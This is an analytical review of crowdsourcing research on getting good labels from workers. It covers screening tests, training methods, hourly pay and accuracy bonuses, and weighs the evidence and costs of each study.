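Mitra, Hutto and Gilbert (2015), in *Comparing Person- and Process-centric Strategies for Obtaining Quality Data*, collected 68,000 labels on Mechanical Turk under 34 conditions, with 40 workers in each. In the first experiment, workers chose from five options to estimate how many people were in a picture, rate the sentiment of tweets, or find the word that did not belong in a list. Some workers faced no filter, while others needed a 95% approval rating and 100 accepted tasks. Others had to answer four of five questions about a difficult passage, label eight of ten training examples correctly, or do both. Half of the groups could also earn a bonus for matching the majority.

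Combining the reading test with training worked significantly better than using no filter or the rating threshold. On the harder tasks, workers with no filter were right 55–80% of the time, compared with 65–90% for workers who had passed a test or training. The bonus helped only when the requester did nothing else beyond the simplest steps. Training may have taught workers something or merely excluded those who could not do the task, and the results do not separate these two effects.

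Mitra and colleagues also claim that selecting and training people beats elaborate processes, and here the evidence is thin. In the second experiment, workers judged the credibility of tweets. Everyone had passed both the reading test and the training, and the groups differed only in the process added on top:

- a bonus for matching the majority
- a bonus based on the Bayesian Truth Serum, a rule that rewards answers more common than workers predict
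- a competition for the most plausible answer
- a second round in which workers picked the best of the earlier answers

None of these was significantly closer to the judgments of three librarians. The majority bonus scored highest only on agreement with the most common answer, which is what it paid workers to give. No unscreened group tried the elaborate processes, so the experiment did not directly compare the two approaches.

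Screening can cost less than competitions or second rounds because a requester pays for it once per worker rather than on every item. At $42.80 per worker kept, screening adds 43 cents to each label if the worker produces 100 labels and 4 cents if the worker produces 1,000.

### What screening costs

A strict test makes recruitment slow. At the rate Zhang and colleagues achieved, a requester who needs 100 workers would have to test about 1,670 and spend about $4,300.

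Screening also burdens workers. Many requesters ask for 5,000 accepted tasks. Kummerfeld estimates from workers' posts on Reddit that this takes about 2.25 months at 20 hours a week, or nearly 200 hours, mostly on badly paid work. His results suggest that 2,500 would do about as well. Workers can also lose a 99% rating unfairly, since two wrongful rejections in the first 100 tasks are enough. When a screening question ends the job for anyone who fails, those workers go unpaid. Zhang and colleagues paid $1 for their test, which by their own figures came to $2 an hour.

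Kummerfeld prefers opening a short paid task to almost everyone and then inviting back those who do well. This costs the requester more at the start, but it spares workers both the unpaid test and the months of low-paid work.

Workers who pass a test may still stop trying afterward. One of the 12 workers in the summary study passed with a single mistake, then submitted most of the ratings in the endurance stage faster than a person could normally read the articles. Removing that worker raised alpha from 0.396 to 0.454. Requesters need to keep checking after the test, for example by including a few gold questions in every batch, and to check how long the work took anyone whose answers differ noticeably from the others'.

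Filters also change who does the work. In *Representativeness and Response Validity Across Nine Opt-In Online Samples*, Cohen and colleagues compare nine online samples with 13,053 people in all. Prolific and CloudResearch gave better data but were less representative of the general population, while Lucid, a large panel service, was more representative but gave worse data. Mechanical Turk did badly on both. Who does the work hardly matters for counting people in a photograph, but it matters for judging whether a tweet is offensive or which of two chatbot answers is better. On such questions, a test marked against the requester's own answers may exclude careful people who disagree with the requester.

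## Training workers with examples, feedback and practice rounds

A strict test turns away people who could have learned the job. Training is the alternative, and it takes five main forms:

| Form | What the worker does | What the requester has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples | Reads finished solutions before starting | A few expert solutions |
| Gold practice | Answers gold questions, then sees the right answers | Answers, ideally with explanations |
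| Reviewing | Judges answers that other workers gave | A stock of earlier answers |
| Expert feedback | Does the task, then reads comments on the result | Expert time for every worker |
| Calibration session | Labels the same cases as other raters, then discusses the differences until everyone applies the rules alike | Several raters at once and someone to lead them |

The effect of training is hard to measure because many workers leave partway through. If the weaker ones leave first, the rest look better even if the training taught them nothing.

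### Reading examples, practising and reviewing

Doroudi, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Toward a Learning Science for Complex Crowdsourcing Tasks*, compared three forms of training on questions that take several web searches to answer. They assigned 1,872 Mechanical Turk workers to five groups. Four groups did two training tasks, then all five got the same five test questions.

| Training | Test answers correct | Average pay for training | Workers who started and finished everything |
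|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | $0 | 38% |
| Two extra questions, no answers shown | 54% | $2.43 | 19% |
| Two gold questions, then an expert's solution | 51% | $2.44 | 19% |
| Reading two expert solutions | 61% | $0.20 | 39% |
| Reviewing two other workers' solutions | 55% | $1.00 | 29% |

Reading two example solutions was the cheapest and most effective form of training. The gain of 13 percentage points is a small effect by the usual convention (Cohen's h, a measure of the gap between two proportions, was 0.25). Among workers who finished all five questions, the gain was 0.42 of the untrained group's standard deviation, which is closer to a medium effect.

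Dropout also affects this comparison least, because 52% of the workers given examples reached the test questions, against 53% of those with no training. In the two groups that had to answer extra questions, only about a quarter of the workers got that far. They were probably the more persistent ones, so the 54% and 51% may overstate the benefit of that kind of training.

Gold practice did worse than reading the same expert solutions, which seems odd. Doroudi and colleagues looked at the wrong answers and found that many workers had stopped one step early, giving an intermediate result as the final answer. Workers with gold practice made this mistake least often. They were the best group on one question where it was common (84% correct, against 67% with no training) and the worst on the only question where it was impossible (26% against 43%). Doroudi and colleagues suspect that people who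 have just tried a question look only at what they got wrong and skip the rest of the solution, much as students do with marked homework.

One advantage of reviewing is that the requester doesn't need to know how to do the task. Doroudi and colleagues noticed that workers did better after reviewing longer solutions, whether or not the solutions were correct, so they ran a second experiment based on this finding. Workers who reviewed a short solution and then a long one got 59% right, the same as those who read expert examples, while workers who reviewed randomly chosen solutions got 57%. These differences are too small to support a conclusion. The claim that reviewing can beat expert examples is based on 34 workers who happened to see two longer solutions and got 69% right. The researchers picked out this group after the experiment, and long solutions may also have driven away less committed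 workers, so the claim needs to be tested in a new experiment.

Gadiraju, Fetahu and Kawase (2015), in *Training Workers for Improving Performance in Crowdsourcing Microtasks*, gave 1,200 workers four kinds of short task. Some workers were trained first, some were trained only when they missed a gold question, and some got no training. Training improved performance by up to 5% and cut the time taken by up to 41%. Both figures are best cases, but they suggest that on simpler tasks, where there is less to learn, training improves workers' speed more than their performance.

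### Practising on gold questions

Gold practice should work better where mistakes come from misunderstanding a rule, since it is good at correcting particular mistakes. In relation extraction, for example, workers mark which facts a sentence states about a person and a place, such as where the person was born or lived. Under the official guidelines of one long-running competition, a sentence that says someone works in Paris does not show that she lives there, although she probably does.

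Liu, Soderland and colleagues (2016), in *Effective Crowd Annotation for Relation Extraction*, taught workers these guidelines with a method they call gated instruction:

1. The worker reads a definition of each relation and labels practice sentences. Each mistake brings up an explanation, and the worker cannot go on until it is corrected.
2. The worker answers five gold questions, chosen because people who have misunderstood the rules tend to get them wrong. Anyone who misses most of them is out.
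3. The paid work comes in batches of 20 questions. Five hidden gold questions appear in the second, fourth and eighth batches, and a worker has to get at least 80% of the last ten right to continue.

Liu and colleagues paid workers 50 cents a batch, plus a dollar for finishing ten, to label 10,000 sentences that another team had already put through a more ordinary process, which used five labels per sentence, a majority vote and two gold questions in every 15. On a sample of 200, the share of marked relations that were correct rose from 50% to 77%, and the share of real relations that workers marked rose from 70% to 78%.

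The better labels also improved the software that Liu and colleagues trained to extract relations. They scored it with F1, which combines those two shares into one number between 0 and 1. With only automatically generated labels, the software scored 0.40. Adding the other team's labels for the 10,000 sentences raised the score to 0.43, while adding the gated labels for the same sentences raised it to 0.47. With 20,000 gated labels, it reached 0.60. They also report that one gated label per sentence was more useful than a majority vote over several.

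Gated instruction both teaches and screens workers, and the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. As in the wheelchair study, workers were graded against the guidelines that the tutorial had taught. This is less of a problem here because the guidelines already existed and the workers' task was to follow them.

The mix of right answers in practice questions can bias the labels workers give afterwards. In *Ensuring quality in crowdsourced search relevance evaluation*, Le, Edmonds and colleagues (2010) asked workers to sort a retailer's search results into "matching", "not matching", "off topic" and "spam". About 83% of the results were "not matching", such as a phone case that came up in a search for the phone. Each worker had to get through 20 practice items, then saw five more among every 20 real ones, with an explanation after each mistake. They ran the job five times in parallel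 and changed only the mix of right answers in the practice items.

Individual workers labeled 69% of the real items correctly when 8% of the practice answers were "not matching". Their accuracy was 79% when that share was 84%, close to the true share, but a worker who always clicked "not matching" would have scored 83%. The majority vote was most accurate, at 87.7%, when the practice items were split almost evenly between "matching" (45%) and "not matching" (47%), compared with 85% for the realistic mix.

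Le and colleagues think that workers learn which answer is common and choose it more often. This improves an individual worker's score, but it also leads workers to make the same mistakes, which a majority vote cannot remove. Only 17 to 37 workers passed the training for each mix of practice items, so the gap between 85% and 87.7% may be due to chance. Still, a requester who needs workers to notice a rare category, such as dangerous advice among harmless answers, should make it common in the practice items.

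### Feedback on a worker's own writing

Some jobs have no answer key because the worker has to write something. In *Shepherding the Crowd Yields Better Work*, Dow, Kulkarni and colleagues (2012) paid Mechanical Turk workers $1.50 to review six products they owned. One group got no feedback. A second group rated each of their own reviews against a checklist, which included whether the review compared the product with others. For the third group, an expert filled in the same checklist and added comments while the worker wrote the next review. The worker read this feedback before starting the review after that.

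An expert scored the reviews from 1 to 9 without knowing which group each came from. The average was 5.69 with no feedback, 6.01 with expert feedback and 6.35 with self-assessment. The gains were about 0.27 and 0.55 standard deviations, based on the spread of scores in the group without feedback, and the difference between the two kinds of feedback was not statistically significant. Scores in the self-assessment group rose by about a quarter of a point with each review, while those in the group without feedback stayed flat. Expert feedback made people revise more (56.5% of reviews, against 24.8% with self-assessment).

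A checklist costs almost nothing per worker, whereas the expert spent about 60 hours rating reviews across all three groups. But the case for self-assessment is weaker than these scores suggest. After removing plagiarists, dropouts and people who took breaks, Dow and colleagues analysed 49 of the 67 workers without feedback, 36 of the 73 with expert feedback and only 20 of the 67 who assessed themselves. They acknowledge that some of the gain may come from poor workers leaving. Ratings from other crowdworkers, who were paid 2 cents per rating, did not differ significantly between the groups. Requesters also cannot use the self-ratings for screening, because workers scored their own reviews 1.8 points higher than the expert did.

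### Repeated expert feedback and re-qualification

Nangia, Sugawara and colleagues (2021), in *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol*, ran a larger trial on harder writing. Workers read a passage and wrote two multiple-choice questions about it, with wrong options that would tempt someone who had only skimmed. Nangia and colleagues assigned Mechanical Turk workers at random to four arms and collected about 1,500 questions from each:

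- In the baseline arm, workers read the instructions, saw good and bad examples and started writing.
- In the justification arm, they also wrote one to three sentences for each question, explaining how to reach the answer and what made it challenging.
- In the expert arm, they took a paid tutorial and went through three small writing rounds. Three experts graded their questions after each round.
- The crowd arm was the same, except that experts graded only the tutorial and the first round. After that, the best fifth of the workers did the grading.

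The grades were used to give workers feedback and to choose who continued. Each worker received a message with their difficulty and creativity scores next to the averages, the share of their questions that graders found ambiguous, and their best and worst questions. The top 60% of those who finished the tutorial advanced to the writing rounds, and the top 80% advanced after each round, with bonuses of $5, $7 and $10. About a fifth of the 150 workers who finished the tutorial took part in the final round, which produced the dataset.

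A question can be hard for a model because it is a bad question, so Nangia and colleagues had other workers answer the questions and measured difficulty as human accuracy minus model accuracy. They used two language models of the time, RoBERTa and UnifiedQA. The gaps below are in percentage points and cover only questions on which the human answers were unanimous.

| Arm | Gap with RoBERTa | Gap with UnifiedQA | Pay per question |
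|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 7.0 | 2.9 | $1.75 |
| Justification | 5.5 | 2.9 | $2.00 |
| Crowd | 9.7 | 1.4 | $5.00 |
| Expert | 13.9 | 6.7 | $3.76 |

Asking workers for justifications did not by itself make the questions harder. When Nangia and colleagues read 100 of the justifications, 48 were copies or near copies of others, and nearly all of these could have gone with any question. The other justifications were generally much better. Workers earned the same whatever they wrote, so the requirement may work better with screening or with pay that depends on the justification.

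Expert feedback roughly doubled the accuracy gap between people and models. It also made the right answer harder to guess without seeing the question. Given only the passage and the answer options, RoBERTa picked the right option 69.9% of the time in the baseline arm and 52.0% in the expert arm.

Grading by other workers cost more and was less effective. Experts agreed moderately well with one another (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.65), but workers agreed poorly (0.33). Questions in the crowd arm got harder mainly between the first and second rounds, right after the only round that experts graded.

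The expert arm's advantage disappears when questions on which people disagreed are included. Over all the questions that ten people answered, the gap between human and UnifiedQA accuracy was 3.0 points in the expert arm and 3.3 in the baseline. Answers were unanimous on 58% of the expert arm's questions, compared with 71% of the baseline's. If those shares hold for the whole dataset, a question with unanimous answers cost about $6.40 in the expert arm and $2.50 in the baseline. The harder questions were also no better for training models, though the datasets may have been too small to show a benefit.

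The study also had no arm that selected workers without giving them feedback. Four-fifths of those who finished the tutorial never reached the final round, so the expert arm may have selected good writers rather than taught workers to write well. The difference may not matter to a requester who only wants a good dataset, but it matters to one deciding how much to spend on comments, because grades alone would be enough to pick the best writers.

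Steering workers towards particular kinds of question, such as ones about causes or the order of events, might be a cheaper way to get questions as hard as the expert arm's. Two existing datasets built this way, CosmosQA and QuAIL, were considerably harder for models than those questions. They also used different kinds of text from the expert arm, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### When training pays for itself

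In the expert arm, workers who reached the final round had spent six or seven hours in training and earned about $120 for it. Once trained, they cost $1.75 a question, the same as the baseline workers. Training and grading raised the total to $4.23 a question, or $3.76 without the experts' time. Over 1,580 questions, that added about $3,900. If the same workers had written 10,000 questions, training and grading would have added 39 cents to each instead of $2.48.

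The same reasoning works for ordinary labels. In this invented example, workers earn $15 an hour and produce 100 labels an hour, so a label costs 15 cents. Untrained workers make so many mistakes that a second worker has to label every item too. After an hour of paid training, one label per item is enough. The training costs $15 and saves 15 cents per item, so it pays for itself after 100 items, or one hour of work. This is true at any wage, because a higher wage raises the cost of the training and of the second label in the same proportion.

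Real jobs are less favourable. Suppose an expert who costs $60 an hour trains ten workers at a time, which adds $6 per worker. Suppose also that half the workers leave before labelling anything, and that 60% of the items still need a second label.

| Assumptions | Items each remaining worker has to label before training pays |
|---|---|
| Everyone stays, no second labels needed | 100 |
| Adding the expert's time | 140 |
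| Half of the trained workers also leave | 280 |
| 60% of items also still need a second label | 700 |

Seven hundred items take seven hours. Contractors who stay on a project for weeks can easily reach that number, but most people on an open platform do a few dozen items and move on. Requesters on open platforms do better with worked examples, which cost Doroudi and colleagues 20 cents a worker.

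Some requesters save money by not paying for training. Le and colleagues told workers they would be paid only if they passed the practice items, and between 7% and 28% of those who did the practice failed. Workers who fail are not paid for their time, and careful workers may avoid the job.

### Calibration sessions

In a calibration session, raters first label the same items separately. They then meet, discuss the items they labeled differently, and agree on how the rules apply. The requester adds these decisions to the instructions, and the raters repeat the exercise with new items until they agree often enough. This suits long projects with a stable group of raters, because the difficult cases change as the work goes on and a tutorial can't cover them all in advance.

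At the hypothetical wage above, a one-hour session for ten raters costs $150 plus the leader's time. If they settle 30 items, each costs at least $5, so the session is worth holding only if it improves later labels. *Working in Pairs* (2018), the closest experimental evidence, reports that workers who could talk to a partner did significantly better work than those working alone, but that the experience had little effect when they later did the same kind of task by themselves. A led session about written rules is different from talking to one partner, but a requester should still write down what the raters decide rather than count on them to remember it.

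A more serious objection is that discussion can remove real differences of judgment along with the mistakes. Nangia and colleagues cite research which found that disagreement can reflect true ambiguity, even in deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Suppose seven of ten raters prefer a short answer and three prefer a longer one. If all ten choose the short answer after discussion, the dataset has no record that anyone preferred the longer one. Agreement would rise just as much if the three had missed a factual error and discussion corrected them, so the rise alone doesn't reveal whether discussion removed a mistake or a preference.

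The usual reply is to record the labels that raters gave before the discussion and keep them beside the agreed ones. Liu and colleagues did something like this when they made their answer key. Two of them labelled the sample separately, agreed on 87% of it, and reported that figure before settling the rest. A requester can then ask raters why they changed each label, to distinguish those who corrected a mistake, such as overlooking a clause in the instructions, from those who gave way because everyone else disagreed.

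Keeping the earlier labels protects only the items that the raters discussed. Raters carry the group's view into later work, so the labels they next make separately are already less independent. To measure this effect, a requester can keep a few raters out of the sessions and have them label a sample of the same items. Limiting discussion to disputes that the written rules can settle, not matters of preference, also helps.

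## Setting the base rate of pay

Base pay affects how many people take a job, who they are and how long they stay. Researchers disagree about whether higher base pay also makes workers label more accurately.

### From a price per item to an hourly wage

A requester on an open platform usually sets a price per item, but workers live on what they earn per hour. The conversion is:

hourly wage = price per item × items accepted ÷ hours spent

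The hours include reading the instructions, taking any unpaid test and working on items that the requester later rejects. A hypothetical job that pays 5 cents for each 12-second item appears to pay $15 an hour. But a worker who spends ten minutes on the instructions and a test, labels 100 items and has five rejected earns $4.75 in half an hour, or $9.50 an hour. A worker who stops after 20 items, with one rejected, earns only about $4 an hour. The requester would have to pay about 8 cents an item for the first worker to earn $15 an hour.

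The time per item has to come from a pilot, because requesters' estimates can be far off. In *When Does More Money Work?*, Ye, You and Robert (2017) paid Mechanical Turk workers either $0.40 or $1.00 for a job they expected to take eight minutes, equivalent to $3 or $7.50 an hour. The job took workers about 21 minutes at the lower rate and 16 at the higher, so they earned roughly $1.15 and $3.70 an hour. These times ran from accepting the job to submitting it, so they included any breaks, and Ye and colleagues later paid everyone extra. Salminen, Kamel and colleagues (2022) add that a flat rate can be unfair when some workers need much longer than others. Requesters can allow for this by basing the price on the time of one of the slower pilot workers instead of the average.

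The best-known measurement of actual earnings, by Hara and others (2018), used records of 2,676 Mechanical Turk workers doing 3.8 million tasks. The median worker earned about $2 an hour, and only 4% earned more than $7.25, the US federal minimum wage. The average requester paid more than $11 an hour, but low-paying requesters posted far more of the work. The estimates depend on how much unpaid time, such as time spent looking for tasks, is counted.

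*Asymmetric Information in Wage Contracts* (Herbst, 2026) provides a more recent benchmark from an experiment in which Prolific workers typed out sentences. Herbst set a rate of 3 cents per correct sentence to roughly match market prices for transcription, and workers paid only that rate typed $7.28 worth of sentences an hour. He also cites a 2024 median of $13 an hour for data-entry specialists on the freelance marketplace Upwork.

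Few rules limit how little a requester can pay. Mechanical Turk accepted prices as low as one cent a task and had no hourly minimum. *Fair payment*, a guide from the workers' group Turkopticon, notes that crowdworkers are legally contractors, so minimum-wage laws do not protect them. Prolific does set a minimum, which was £6 or $8 an hour in 2025.

### The 2009 experiments

In 2009 Winter Mason and Duncan Watts published two Mechanical Turk experiments that later work on pay usually starts from. In the first, workers sorted sets of traffic-camera photographs into chronological order. Mason and Watts varied the difficulty of the sets and paid nothing, 1 cent, 5 cents or 10 cents per set. Workers could stop whenever they liked. Those on higher rates sorted more sets but were no more accurate.

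Mason and Watts then asked workers what the work was worth. Every group named an amount a few cents above what it was paid, so workers paid 10 cents thought they deserved more than workers paid 1 cent did. Mason and Watts attributed this to anchoring, the tendency to judge an amount against the first figure one sees. If so, workers paid 10 cents feel no better paid than workers paid 1 cent, and have no more reason to take care. The survey answers fit this explanation but do not prove it, because workers gave them after the work and the experiment did not vary the anchor separately from the pay.

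The second experiment compared two ways of paying workers to find hidden words in a grid of letters. One group earned a piece rate for each word found, and the other earned a quota payment only for finding all the words in a puzzle. The amount paid again affected how much work people did but not how well they did it, while the quota produced better work for less money. A likely reason is that workers on a piece rate can find the easy words and move on, while workers on a quota earn nothing for a puzzle they leave unfinished.

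A labelling job has the same problem when workers must mark every error in a passage and the requester pays for each one they mark. Paying for a completed passage removes the reason to skip hard errors, provided the requester can tell whether the passage is complete. This scheme also moves risk to the worker, who may search for ten minutes and earn nothing because of one obscure word.

According to The Penn Gazette, Watts used these results in a lecture to question the belief that higher salaries bring better performance. The experiments give little support for such a broad claim, because they covered payments of a few cents for short puzzles, from requesters the workers might never deal with again.

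### Studies that agree and studies that do not

Buhrmester, Kwang and Gosling (2011) reached a similar result with surveys. They offered Mechanical Turk workers between 2 and 50 cents to fill in personality questionnaires of different lengths. Low pay and long surveys slowed recruitment, but workers at every rate gave about equally consistent answers to related questions.

Andersen and Lau (2018), in *Pay Rates and Subject Performance in Social Science Experiments*, paid 364 Mechanical Turk workers $2, $4, $6 or $8 for a simulated election that could take an hour. Workers chose what to read about the candidates and then voted. Andersen and Lau measured who joined, how many attention checks they passed, how much they read and what they thought of the candidates. They found two differences among dozens of comparisons, where a few should appear by chance. The $8 group opened the most items in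 the primary election, but the $6 group opened the fewest, and workers on lower pay were more confident about one of their votes.

The $2 group passed two of the attention checks 88% and 86% of the time, while the other groups always passed them. The published percentages and test statistics fit 15 passes out of 17 and 6 out of 7, so the gap amounts to three failed checks. The study is also weak evidence that pay has no effect. With 70 to 99 people on each rate, it could easily have missed a modest effect. Even the difference between 54% women in the $2 group and 35% in the $6 group was not statistically significant.

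In a longer-running experiment with 359 Mechanical Turk workers, neither starting pay nor later raises had much effect on performance, but pay did affect whether workers thought they were treated fairly and whether they came back.

Litman, Robinson and Rosenzweig (2015) found that pay affected the quality of survey answers from workers in India but not from workers in the United States. Researchers cannot assign workers to countries at random, and the two groups also differ in their other sources of income and their familiarity with English-language surveys. Still, the result suggests that a pilot in one country may not predict how pay affects quality in another.

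Ye and colleagues thought perceived fairness might explain how pay affects the quality of work. To test effort, they gave 152 workers two minutes to click a moving button as often as they could. To test attention, they showed the workers a page that told them to click its title instead of answering the question below it. The workers then rated the fairness of their pay from 1 to 5. The average rating was 2.92 among workers paid $0.40 and 3.59 among those paid $1.00. Each extra point of perceived fairness was associated with 5.6 more clicks, but with no difference on the attention task.

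Ye and colleagues conclude that higher pay improves work on effort-responsive tasks by making workers feel fairly treated, but their figures show no overall improvement. After adjusting for age, education and other characteristics, the better-paid group made 3.6 fewer clicks than the other group, on an average of 147, a difference well within the margin of error. Feeling fairly treated would have added about four clicks, but something else cancelled out the gain. Clicking fast may also have raised the fairness ratings, rather than the other way round. One of the three statements workers rated was "My payment is justified given my performance", and people who had clicked fast had more reason to agree with it.

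In two other studies, higher pay sometimes made the work worse. Nesta, a British innovation foundation, describes an experiment on labelling disaster information in which higher pay did not always bring more or better work and sometimes made the labels less accurate. Kosinski, Bachrach and colleagues (2012), in *Crowd IQ*, gave Mechanical Turk workers a standard IQ test and found that paying too much, as well as too little, could lower performance. Ho and others (2015) found that extra pay raised quality, but they offered it as a bonus for good work, and it helped only on tasks where more effort improves the results.

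### Why the results conflict

Some of these tasks left little room for improvement. In the election study, workers passed 93% to 98% of the attention checks whatever their pay, so even a large increase in attention would barely have raised the pass rate. At the other extreme, a worker who cannot see the difference between photographs taken seconds apart will not label them more accurately by looking harder. Pay can affect accuracy through effort only on tasks between these extremes.

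The threat of rejection may also hide the effect of pay. Even when the rate is flat, requesters on an open platform can reject work, so workers on the lowest rate have a reason to reach an acceptable standard, and a higher rate adds little. Kosinski and colleagues found that workers did better on the IQ test when wrong answers could damage their reputations, which fits this account. But it does not fully explain Andersen and Lau's results. They point out that nobody can check whether a person is voting "normally" in a simulated election, so their workers had much less to fear, and pay still made no clear difference.

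Pay can also change who takes the job. If a higher rate attracts better workers, quality rises even though nobody tries harder, and a comparison of two advertised rates cannot show which of the two happened. Herbst designed his experiment to separate them:

1. He recruited 3,030 people on Prolific for a five-minute typing job that paid $1.00 plus 3 cents per correct sentence.
2. Most of them then got a choice. They could keep the 3 cents per sentence or swap it for a fixed sum, which Herbst set at random between 10 cents and $1.75, or $1.20 to $21 an hour.
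3. After workers had chosen, but before they began typing, he raised the pay of some of those who had taken a lower fixed sum to the top rate of $21 an hour.

The surprise raises barely changed output. The size of the original offer made a large difference, even between people who all ended up on the same $21:

| Fixed offer the worker had accepted | Value of correct sentences per hour | Correct sentences in five minutes |
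|---|---|---|
| $1.20 to $3.00 an hour | $4.62 | about 13 |
| $3.60 to $9.60 an hour | $6.04 | about 17 |
| $10.80 an hour or more | $6.56 | about 18 |

Fast typists turned down the low offers because they could earn more per sentence, so only slower typists accepted them. Herbst estimates that a 10% higher offer raised the average output of those who accepted it by just under 1%. The pattern held after he adjusted for age, employment and number of past Prolific tasks, so a requester could not have picked out the fast typists from their profiles.

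Herbst's experiment is a limited guide to labelling. Everyone in it had already taken the advertised job, so it measured who preferred a fixed sum to a piece rate, not who would have ignored the job. About 88% of the typed sentences were correct, so workers probably differed mostly in speed. The result may not carry over to judgments where fast workers are no better than slow ones.

A requester can borrow the method. Suppose the two prices are 10 and 20 cents:

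| Design | What differs between the groups | What a gap in quality measures |
|---|---|---|
| Advertise 10 cents to some workers and 20 cents to others | Who accepts, and how hard they try | Both effects together |
| Advertise 10 cents to everyone, then raise some workers to 20 cents just before they start | How hard they try | Effort |
| Advertise 10 cents to some and 20 cents to others, then raise the first group to 20 cents just before they start | Who accepted | Selection |

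The groups offered different pay have to run at the same time, with workers assigned to them at random. Ye and colleagues ran one pay rate at a time so that workers would not learn of the other, and Andersen and Lau appear to have offered at least the $2 rate on a separate day. Running rates at different times can confuse the effect of pay with differences in who was online. A requester who suspects that fear of rejection is keeping quality up can also test this by promising randomly chosen workers that every submission will be paid.

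If higher pay improves labels by attracting better workers, a good qualification test may achieve the same improvement for less money, but a test won't replace higher pay if the improvement comes from workers trying harder.

### Speed, drop-out and volume

There is much stronger evidence that pay changes how much work gets done. Horton and Chilton (2010) measured Mechanical Turk workers' reservation wages, meaning the lowest wage at which someone will do a task. They paid workers less for each successive block of a simple clicking task and recorded when the workers quit. The median reservation wage was $1.38 an hour. Around that level, a 10% higher wage would bring in about 4% more workers, so doubling the pay would bring in roughly a third more if the relationship held that far up. Requesters can therefore get work done somewhat faster by paying more, but the extra speed is expensive.

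Some workers seemed to respond to an earnings target as well as the wage, and a number of them preferred totals divisible by five cents. A worker who stops on reaching a target may do fewer items when each one pays more, so higher pay does not lead everyone to do more work.

Pay may matter more for keeping workers than for recruiting them for the first batch. In the experiment with 359 workers, pay predicted who dropped out but not how well people worked. Dropout matters most in jobs that train workers first. Andersen and Lau found that pay had much less effect on recruitment for a single session, with batches at lower rates filling only slightly more slowly. However, their lowest rate was $2, far above the few cents paid in the earlier experiments.

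In Ye and colleagues' study, better-paid workers finished sooner but did no better on either task. A higher price per item may also encourage a few fast people to stay all day and do much of the job. Capping the number of items per worker prevents this, but gives up some of the speed that the requester paid for.

These findings don't justify paying workers as little as they will accept. Andersen and Lau found that pay had no effect on quality, but they still argue that researchers owe workers a fair wage, and mention $6 an hour as the rate that workers and academics had suggested. Ye and colleagues also found that workers paid $1.00 were more satisfied with the job than those paid $0.40.

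### Higher pay or more labels

A requester with extra money can pay more for each label or buy several labels and take the majority answer. In this invented example, workers paid 10 cents per label are right 70% of the time, and workers paid 20 cents are right 80% of the time. To calculate the accuracy of a majority vote, the example assumes that workers' errors are independent and that each question has two possible answers.

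| What the requester buys | Cost per item | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One label at 20 cents | $0.20 | 80.0% |
| Two labels at 10 cents, and a third only if they disagree | $0.24 | 78.4% |
| Three labels at 10 cents | $0.30 | 78.4% |
| Three labels at 20 cents | $0.60 | 89.6% |
| Nine labels at 10 cents | $0.90 | 90.1% |

One well-paid label is more accurate than a vote among three low-paid ones and costs a third less. The advantage grows if the low-paid workers make some of the same mistakes, because the vote is then less accurate than the table shows.

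One 20-cent label is more accurate than the three-way vote only if the higher pay raises workers' accuracy above 78.4%. If it raises accuracy only to 75%, the requester saves 10 cents an item but gets worse labels. If it doesn't raise accuracy at all, the requester pays twice as much for each label and gets the same quality. Most of the experiments above found little or no gain in accuracy from higher flat pay, so expecting a jump from 70% to 80% is optimistic unless the higher pay attracts noticeably better workers.

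Majority voting is also better than higher pay when low-paid workers are already accurate. If three independent workers are each right 95% of the time, their majority vote is right 99.3% of the time, which removes 86% of the errors that one of them would make. Higher pay would have to eliminate nearly all mistakes to do as well, and voting is well suited to the occasional slips that careful people make. If each worker is right only 70% of the time, the vote removes only 28% of the errors.

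For preference comparisons, a requester may also want several labels per item, because a single label can't show real differences in taste, however much the requester pays for it.

The requester can settle this with a trial that uses gold questions to measure accuracy at both prices. Reliably telling 70% accuracy from 80% takes about 290 labels at each price, or about $87 in total at these rates. That figure assumes the labels are independent, but labels from the same worker are not, so the trial will need more labels and should spread the items over many workers. It should also use the same instructions and filters as the main job.

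## Adding a bonus for accurate labels

Higher base pay goes to every worker, but an accuracy bonus goes only to those who reach a stated standard, so a requester can use a bonus to offer the same top payment for less money. In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015) ran experiments on Mechanical Turk to find out when such bonuses improve the work.

### A dollar for finding typos

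Ho and colleagues planted 20 spelling mistakes in articles of 500 to 700 words and paid workers 50 cents to find and correct them. The 1,000 workers accepted the job before they learned of any extra pay, so the results do not depend on which workers each offer would have attracted. Ho and colleagues then assigned each worker at random to one of three offers:

- no extra pay
- an extra $1 for everyone
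- an extra $1 for those who found at least 75% of the typos that other workers found

Half of the workers on each offer also read that they would get the 50 cents if they found at least one typo. The first typo came before the third line, so the payment was almost guaranteed. The table shows how many typos each group found compared with workers on the ordinary job, who had neither extra pay nor a guarantee.

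| Extra pay | No guarantee | Base pay guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| None | (comparison group) | 1.5 fewer |
| $1 for everyone | 1.3 more | about the same |
| $1 for finding 75% | 1.3 more | no clear change from the group without the guarantee |

Removing the risk of rejection made workers on flat pay less careful, which supports the suspicion that fear of rejection keeps quality up when pay is low. It made little difference to workers who could earn a bonus. On Mechanical Turk, a requester could pay a bonus only on work already accepted, so a worker trying for 75% had little reason to worry about rejection.

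The unconditional dollar worked as well as the bonus, so this is one of the few experiments in which higher flat pay improved the work. The bonus was much cheaper, however. About 47% of workers earned it, which brought average pay to $0.97, against $1.50 when everyone got the dollar. The cost of each extra typo found was:

- with the bonus, (0.97 − 0.50) ÷ 1.3 = $0.36
- with higher flat pay, (1.50 − 0.50) ÷ 1.3 = $0.77

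Both gains barely reached statistical significance, so these costs are rough. A second proofreader may also be a better buy than either. A second worker who is paid 50 cents and finds just two typos that the first one missed costs 25 cents per typo. This works because a requester can merge two lists of typos. If two workers choose different categories for the same photograph, the requester only gets a tie, so a bonus is more attractive for that kind of task.

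### Setting the standard and the amount

In a second round of proofreading, Ho and colleagues kept the $1 bonus and changed what workers had to do to earn it.

| Standard for the $1 bonus | Typos found, compared with no bonus |
|---|---|
| At least 5 typos | about 0.8 fewer |
| 25% of the typos other workers found | 1.1 more |
| 75% of the typos other workers found | 1.2 more |
| 100% of the typos other workers found | no significant difference |

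The gain at 25% was not quite significant by the usual test, but it was close to the gain at 75%, so the exact standard doesn't seem to matter much between 25% and 75%. At 100%, some workers may have given up on a bonus they thought they could not win.

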